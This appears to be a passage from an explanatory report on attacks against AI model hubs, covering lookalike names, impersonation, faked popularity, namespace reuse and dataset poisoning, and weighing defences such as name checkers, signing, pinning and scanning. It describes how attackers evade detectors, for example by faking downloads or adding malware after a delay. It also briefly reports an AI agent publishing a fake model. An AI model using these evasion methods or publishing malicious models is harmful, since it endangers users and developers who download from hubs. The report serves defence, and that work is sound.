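Large-scale poisoning through model hubs still seems unlikely, mainly because malware is much simpler and attackers have had little trouble spreading it. A patient attacker targeting a particular small company is a more realistic worry, especially if that company automatically retrains its assistant on the newest version of someone else's dataset.

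## Which defences work against which attack?

No single defence works against all four attacks. Lookalike names, impersonation and faked popularity mislead people who are still choosing a repository, while namespace reuse affects people whose programs already contain a repository's address. The table shows roughly how much each defence helps when people use it properly.

| Defence | Who acts | Lookalike names | Impersonation | Faked popularity | Namespace reuse |
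|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never releasing old addresses | Hub | No | No | No | Yes |
| Checking new names for similarity | Hub | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Verifying more publishers | Hub | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Removing fake likes, counting distinct users | Hub | No | No | Partly | No |
| Following a link from the publisher's site | User | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Using only approved publishers | User | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
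| Revision pinning | User | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping an internal copy | User | No | No | No | Yes |
| Waiting before using new uploads | User | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Checking signatures | User | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Scanning for malware | Both | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Most of these defences protect people who download datasets as well as people who download models. The main exception is malware scanning, which can't detect a poisoned row.

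### Keeping strangers away from old addresses

Hugging Face could prevent most namespace reuse by never letting a new owner publish at an old address. A program that still requested "bluefinch-ai/heron-7b" would get an error or be redirected to the original Heron model, so it couldn't download a stranger's files from that address.

As of 2025, GitHub, npm and PyPI all have weaker rules than this. GitHub usually lets new users take a released account name. But if people cloned a project more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account, GitHub permanently bars anyone else from using that combination of account name and repository name. On npm, a publisher who removes every version of a package has to wait 24 hours before publishing under that name again, and nobody can ever reuse an old version number. PyPI lets anyone register the name of a deleted project but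 doesn't accept a file with the same name as an earlier one.

The npm and PyPI rules mainly help people who ask for an exact version, because an attacker has to publish under a new number. They would do little on Hugging Face, where programs get the newest version unless they specify another.

GitHub's rule would suit Hugging Face better because both sites use two-part addresses. Its weakness is the threshold of 100 downloads in a week, which would exclude a dataset that one company's training script fetches once a month, or a model that was popular three years ago but still appears in tutorials. There is no obvious technical need for a threshold, since a list of every address ever used would be tiny compared with the models.

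If Hugging Face retired every old address, a stranger could still register "bluefinch-ai" and publish new models there, but none called "heron-7b", so existing programs would be safe. Retiring the account name as well would be safer, because visitors might still mistake the stranger for Bluefinch.

### Checking new names against famous ones

A hub can also compare each new name with well-known ones and block or review it if it looks too similar. *TypoSmart* (2025), an early draft of the ConfuGuard paper, reports that npm blocks names very close to those of popular packages and that PyPI has a policy against deceptively similar names.

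The simplest comparison counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. This works well for misspellings such as "bluefnich", which is only two changes from "bluefinch". It would miss "facebook-llama" as an imitation of "meta-llama", because turning "meta" into "facebook" takes seven changes.

ConfuGuard is a program designed to detect both. It first picks out the repositories worth imitating, which on Hugging Face means those with at least 1,000 downloads a week. It then compares other names with theirs by counting changed characters and by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for names with similar spelling or meaning. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the embeddings using about 9.1 million package names. For Hugging Face, the program compares account names and repository names separately, because otherwise it would often flag similarly named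 models from the same publisher.

A second stage tries to remove the harmless lookalikes. It checks, for example, whether the package has a different purpose, shares a maintainer with the original, or has a clear description. Some of these checks use a language model. Human analysts review whatever is left.

On Hugging Face, the program flagged "TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF", which resembles a repository by "TheBloke" that had 92,000 downloads a month. Jiang and colleagues list it as suspicious but don't describe any malware in it.

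ConfuGuard ignores Hugging Face repositories in which both the account name and the repository name differ from the original, because its designers thought these were unlikely to confuse anyone and hadn't seen such an attack. This would have helped the recent attacker who used "MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny", which differed from the names of Alibaba's models in both parts.

The program also compares a popular repository only with repositories that have at least ten times as many downloads. The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, so by then the program would have compared it only with repositories that had at least 2.4 million. Faking popularity can therefore hide a lookalike name from the program. Checking names at publication would avoid this problem, since every repository starts with no downloads.

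### ConfuGuard's error rates

The final paper by Jiang and colleagues reports that the second stage cut false positives from 80% to 28% and added about 14 seconds per package. The 28% is a share of harmless packages whose names had already looked suspicious, not of all packages. The paper also reports that analysts had confirmed 630 real attacks that the program found.

An earlier version of the paper gave a false-positive rate of 13%, so the figure depends heavily on the packages tested. In *AgentGuard*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ConfuGuard on two collections. On publicly documented attacks, it caught 82% of the deceptive packages and wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless ones. On harder cases from a security company's daily work, it did barely better than chance, catching 53% of the deceptive packages and wrongly flagging 49% of the harmless ones.

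Neither version of the ConfuGuard paper gives a separate error rate for Hugging Face. The draft version, *TypoSmart*, reports that its program flagged nothing in a random sample of Hugging Face repositories, whose size it gives as both 5,000 and 10,000. In 2025, researchers found that about one in 650 models on Hugging Face was a lookalike. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 8 lookalikes and a sample of 10,000 about 15, so finding none by chance would be very unlikely. The draft's program probably checked for a narrower kind of resemblance, so the lack of flags doesn't show that the sample contained no lookalikes.

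### A small error rate on a large hub

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still produce an unmanageable number of alarms, because nearly everything on a hub is harmless.

Suppose a hub has 3.27 million models, about as many as Hugging Face, and 500 of them are malicious. A checker catches 90% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 450 correct alarms and about 32,700 false ones, so only one alarm in 74 will be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, one analyst would need nearly three years to review them all.

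Now suppose that the hub first narrows the search to models with lookalike names. At one in 650, there are about 5,000 of these, assuming for simplicity that they include all 500 malicious models. Even if the checker is much worse and wrongly flags 28% of the other 4,500, it will raise only 1,260 false alarms alongside the 450 correct ones. About one alarm in four will be correct, and working through the list will take less than two months.

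The catch is that any malicious model without a lookalike name escapes.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues) reports false-positive rates of 15% to 30% for malware detectors on PyPI. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, so even a 15% rate would produce about 375 false alarms daily. A 1% rate would produce 25, which a small team could review. This difference in workload is presumably why *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues) states that the people who run a repository site need a very low false-positive rate, while other users of a detector may have different needs.

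### Evidence that attackers can and can't fake

ConfuGuard relies mostly on metadata, such as a package's description, maintainers and version history. An attacker writes much of this metadata and can copy it from the package they are imitating.

Li and colleagues follow Halder and colleagues in separating metadata by how easy it is to manipulate. Descriptions, licences and links are easy to fake, but the date a package first appeared is hard to fake because the site records it. AgentGuard uses both kinds and also compares the package's contents with those of the original, including its size, file list and code.

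To test this, Li and colleagues changed the easily faked metadata of every deceptive package to look honest. The table shows the share of deceptive packages that different versions of the program caught before and after this change. All versions also compared names.

| Evidence used besides the name | Documented attacks | Cases from daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Easily faked metadata | 91% → 11% | 60% → 41% |
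| Age, popularity and similar context | 90% → 90% | 53% → 53% |
| Age, context and contents | 92% → 92% | 61% → 61% |
| All of the above (AgentGuard) | 92% → 85% | 64% → 43% |

Li and colleagues recommend the full version, which has the best overall scores when nobody fakes anything. But there is a good case for leaving out the easily faked metadata. Including it raised the catch rate on the harder cases from 61% to 64%, but lowered it to 43% once attackers had adapted, which they have good reason to do if they know how the program works.

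Li and colleagues tested software packages, and their database of 34 sites doesn't include Hugging Face. The distinction should still apply to models, because a model's card, licence and linked paper are easy to copy but its files are not. The most popular fake Qwen2 model contained a script instead of a neural network, and comparing file sizes would have exposed it immediately.

Comparing contents would be much less useful against data poisoning. A copied dataset with a few hundred altered rows would look almost identical to the original, and a program like AgentGuard may take that similarity as a sign of honesty. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker can similarly hide a small piece of malicious code in an otherwise faithful copy. They also warn that a patient attacker can build up an account's history before using the account in an attack.

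### More badges and better counts

If Hugging Face verified many more publishers, typically by checking that they control a web domain, a missing badge would be a stronger warning than it is today. But this would help only people who look for the badge, and, as Protect AI noted, people who download with code never see it.

The loading software could solve this by letting users refuse anything from an unverified account. That would also stop many takeovers of old names, because a stranger who registers "bluefinch-ai" normally has no email address at Bluefinch's domain. But if Bluefinch has closed down and let its domain expire, the stranger may be able to buy the domain too.

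Hugging Face is better placed than outsiders to detect fake likes. It can look for groups of accounts that keep liking the same repositories, as StarScout did with stars on GitHub, and it knows when each account joined and which internet addresses it used. It could leave likes from day-old accounts out of the trending rank until the accounts had some history. This wouldn't stop attackers who use hijacked accounts, and it would delay counting some likes from genuine newcomers.

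Counting distinct users would make fake downloads more expensive. Under the current rule for models, one machine could probably have produced all 244,000 downloads of the fake Privacy Filter. If the hub counted each internet address once a day, the attackers would have needed about 244,000 addresses, some of which they could rent. ReversingLabs, a security company, found a tool that attackers used to inflate download counts on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET software. The tool kept switching addresses, identified itself as different programs and paused for random lengths of time.

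Even so, the number of distinct users would be a better public figure than raw downloads. Counting users would also remove most of the harmless repeat downloads from automated tests, although people who share an address at a university would still count as one user.

### What Hugging Face has changed

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has changed its rules on old names since Saraf and Balassiano reported their takeovers in September 2025. In 2026, Gu and colleagues still described deleted names as reusable, but they collected at least some of their data in spring 2025, before the takeovers were reported.

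The company removed the fake Privacy Filter repository after HiddenLayer reported it. It is not publicly known whether the company also changed how it counts downloads or ranks trending repositories.

In May 2026 Hugging Face also added the filter that hides conversions and retrained copies, which may help people find originals. In June it introduced short-lived tokens for automated publishing, which make it harder to hijack a genuine account. Neither change prevents a stranger from taking an old name or buying likes.

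### Starting from the publisher's own site

Someone who wants OpenAI's Privacy Filter can follow the link to the hub from OpenAI's website. This avoids the hub's search results and trending list, where lookalike names and fake popularity mislead users.

A link is evidence that a repository is genuine only if it leads from the publisher to the repository. Anyone can put OpenAI's address on a model card, and the fake Privacy Filter linked to OpenAI's own PDF.

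This method works only for official releases, so it doesn't help people who want an "uncensored" version. An old link can also become dangerous if the publisher has since given up its account name, so it is safer to start from a page the publisher still maintains.

A company can do this check once for everyone by keeping a list of approved publishers and blocking downloads from other accounts. This would have stopped every lookalike described so far, unless someone had approved it by mistake. It wouldn't stop namespace reuse, because the stranger's account has exactly the name on the list, or an attacker who used a stolen token to publish from an approved account.

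A strict list also excludes most conversions and many useful datasets, because they come from small accounts. Staff who need one may download it at home or ask for so many exceptions that the list no longer restricts much. It might be more workable to approve individual repositories from lesser-known publishers after somebody has inspected them.

### Revision pinning and internal copies

Revision pinning protects a program against changes made after its developer chose a model. The developer adds a commit identifier, which names one exact version of the repository:

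`from_pretrained("bluefinch-ai/heron-7b", revision="abcdef1234567890")`

Git calculates each commit identifier from the repository's contents and history, so in practice a stranger can't give different files the same identifier. If somebody takes over "bluefinch-ai" and uploads another "heron-7b", the hub won't find the requested commit, and the download will fail. The developer should use the full identifier rather than a label such as "main" or "v1.0", because the new owner can create the same label.

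Pinning also protects against a publisher who makes a harmless model harmful. Anyone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have kept the harmless chat template.

But pinning preserves a wrong first choice too. Someone who found the model on 27 November and pinned it would have kept the malicious template. Pinning also keeps out corrections, such as a dataset update that removes bad rows.

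It also does not fix anything the repository fetches from elsewhere, such as the fake Privacy Filter's command or the pictures in a dataset that lists only their web addresses.

For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and checking the repository, then copying it to storage that the company controls. An internal copy keeps working if the publisher deletes the original, whereas a pinned download may then fail. The copy takes up storage, and somebody has to decide when to update it. It also preserves mistakes, so a company that copies a poisoned dataset will keep training on it until somebody notices.

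Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to search their own code for model addresses that strangers could claim. These can appear in unexpected places, including default settings, comments and the explanatory text inside programs. The search is worth repeating because a safe address becomes vulnerable if its owner later leaves the hub.

### Waiting before using something new

Waiting a week or two before using a new model gives other people time to discover an attack. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter within about a day of its rise, and Hugging Face disabled Mir2k's models within a week of their creation. Someone who waited two weeks would have avoided both without knowing anything about malware. The fake Qwen2 campaign lasted from September until at least late October, so waiting two weeks might not have helped.

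Attackers can wait too. SLSA (2024), a set of guidelines for securing software, describes how the owner of a lookalike package can first publish a faithful copy of the original and add the harmful part in a later update. In *TypoSmart*'s data on npm packages with deceptive names, 208 contained malware from the first day, 28 received it after exactly 13 days, and three others received it after 64, 163 and 634 days. The identical 13-day delay suggests that one person or group was behind most of the 28.

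A waiting period should apply to every new version as well as to the first upload. A user who waits two weeks, installs a clean package and then accepts each update immediately has little protection.

Waiting also depends on others checking new uploads. Automated scanners do this whether or not anyone uses the uploads, so waiting should still work if many users become cautious. It is much weaker against poisoned datasets, because two weeks without complaints is little evidence of safety if nobody has trained a model on the data yet.

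### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets a user check that a model or dataset came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher's software calculates a digital fingerprint for each file, then signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one row of a dataset has changed.

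Signing is a strong defence against namespace reuse. A stranger who takes over Bluefinch's account name doesn't get Bluefinch's private key and can't produce a valid signature. Signing would also protect users if an intruder without the key changed files on the hub's servers.

Signatures protect users only if they know in advance whose signature to expect. A stranger called "bluefinch-research" can sign a fake Heron with their own key, and software that accepts any valid signature will accept it. Software that also accepts unsigned files gives no protection, because the attacker can leave the signature out.

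A signature also doesn't show that a file is good or safe. If a laboratory mistakenly includes somebody else's poisoned rows in its dataset and signs the result, the signature will be valid but users will still get the poisoned rows. Converting a model also changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models, which can also sign a folder of data. In 2023, only 0.21% of the Hugging Face model repositories that Jiang, Synovic and colleagues examined had any signed changes. A signed change in Git is also more limited than a signed model, because it identifies the author of one edit.

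Low adoption of signing is partly self-perpetuating. Almost no repositories have signatures, so users can't insist on them, and publishers gain little from signing because almost no users check. A large laboratory could start to change this by signing its own releases and stating on its website which identity the signatures should show.

### What malware scanners miss

Scanning can catch malicious code however the user reached the repository, but scanners have missed several of the cases in the earlier sections. Hugging Face's scan didn't flag the fake Alshaya account's file, antivirus programs flagged neither of Mir2k's models, and the hub showed no warning for the second fake model from the AI agent ARTEX.

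Scanners also raise many false alarms. When JFrog (2025) announced its own scanner for Hugging Face, it complained of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing model scanners. JFrog had a product to promote, but the complaint fits the figures for PyPI. People who see warnings on many harmless models soon learn to ignore the warnings.

A clean scan is weak evidence of safety. Users can reduce the damage from an attack that the scan misses by leaving `trust_remote_code` off, choosing formats that hold only weights, and opening unfamiliar models on a machine that stores no passwords or access keys.

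### Who pays for stricter rules

Rules that hinder attackers often also hinder honest people who are new, anonymous or working in small groups. Large companies have domains, lawyers and staff who can answer a hub's questions, while a student with a good dataset may have only a personal account created last week.

Several of ConfuGuard's rules favour established publishers. One favours packages from well-known maintainers, as judged by a language model from the maintainer's name. Another favours packages with more than five versions or an update in the last 30 days. A newcomer's first upload may fail the first test, and can pass the second only if it was made in the last 30 days.

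A false alarm can also do lasting harm. ConfuGuard once flagged a legitimate package that had no description, and its owner complained of reputational damage. The owner was a customer of the company running ConfuGuard, and the company responded by adding its customers to a list of trusted publishers. This solved the customer's problem but didn't protect publishers who weren't customers.

Stricter rules can also catch people who are trying to help. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes a risk for programs that load a model from a local folder, such as "checkpoints/my-model". That path looks like a hub address, so if the folder is missing, loading software may look for the model on Hugging Face instead. Researchers registered unclaimed account names such as "checkpoints" to keep attackers from using them. Hugging Face locked their account and later restored it.

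Requiring everyone to prove their identity would probably do the most harm. Some people have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym, such as an employer or government that might object to their work. "TheBloke", whose name the lookalike "TheBlock" imitated, attracted a very large number of downloads without a real name in its address. Criminals can still evade the requirement by stealing an identity or hijacking a verified account.

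One reply is that users often need to know whether releases come from the same publisher more than they need to know who that publisher is. A pseudonymous publisher can sign every release with the same key, without a passport or web domain, and people who trusted the earlier releases can then check that the same person made the new one. Signing doesn't help at first, when nobody has a reason to trust the key.

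A hub can also restrict promotion instead of publication. Hugging Face could let anyone upload immediately but keep a new account's repositories off the trending list until a person has reviewed them, or show a warning when a name closely resembles a famous one. A newcomer could still send the link to colleagues and get downloads. The delay would annoy a student whose dataset deserved attention at once, but much less than a ban would. It would do far more harm to an attacker whose plan depends on reaching first place within 18 hours.

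Reserving old addresses barely affects newcomers, since few need the exact address of somebody else's deleted model. It mainly inconveniences owners who want to reorganize their own accounts, as the owner of "PramaLLC" did. A permanent rule would need an exception for owners who can show that they control both accounts, and somebody at the hub would have to handle the requests.
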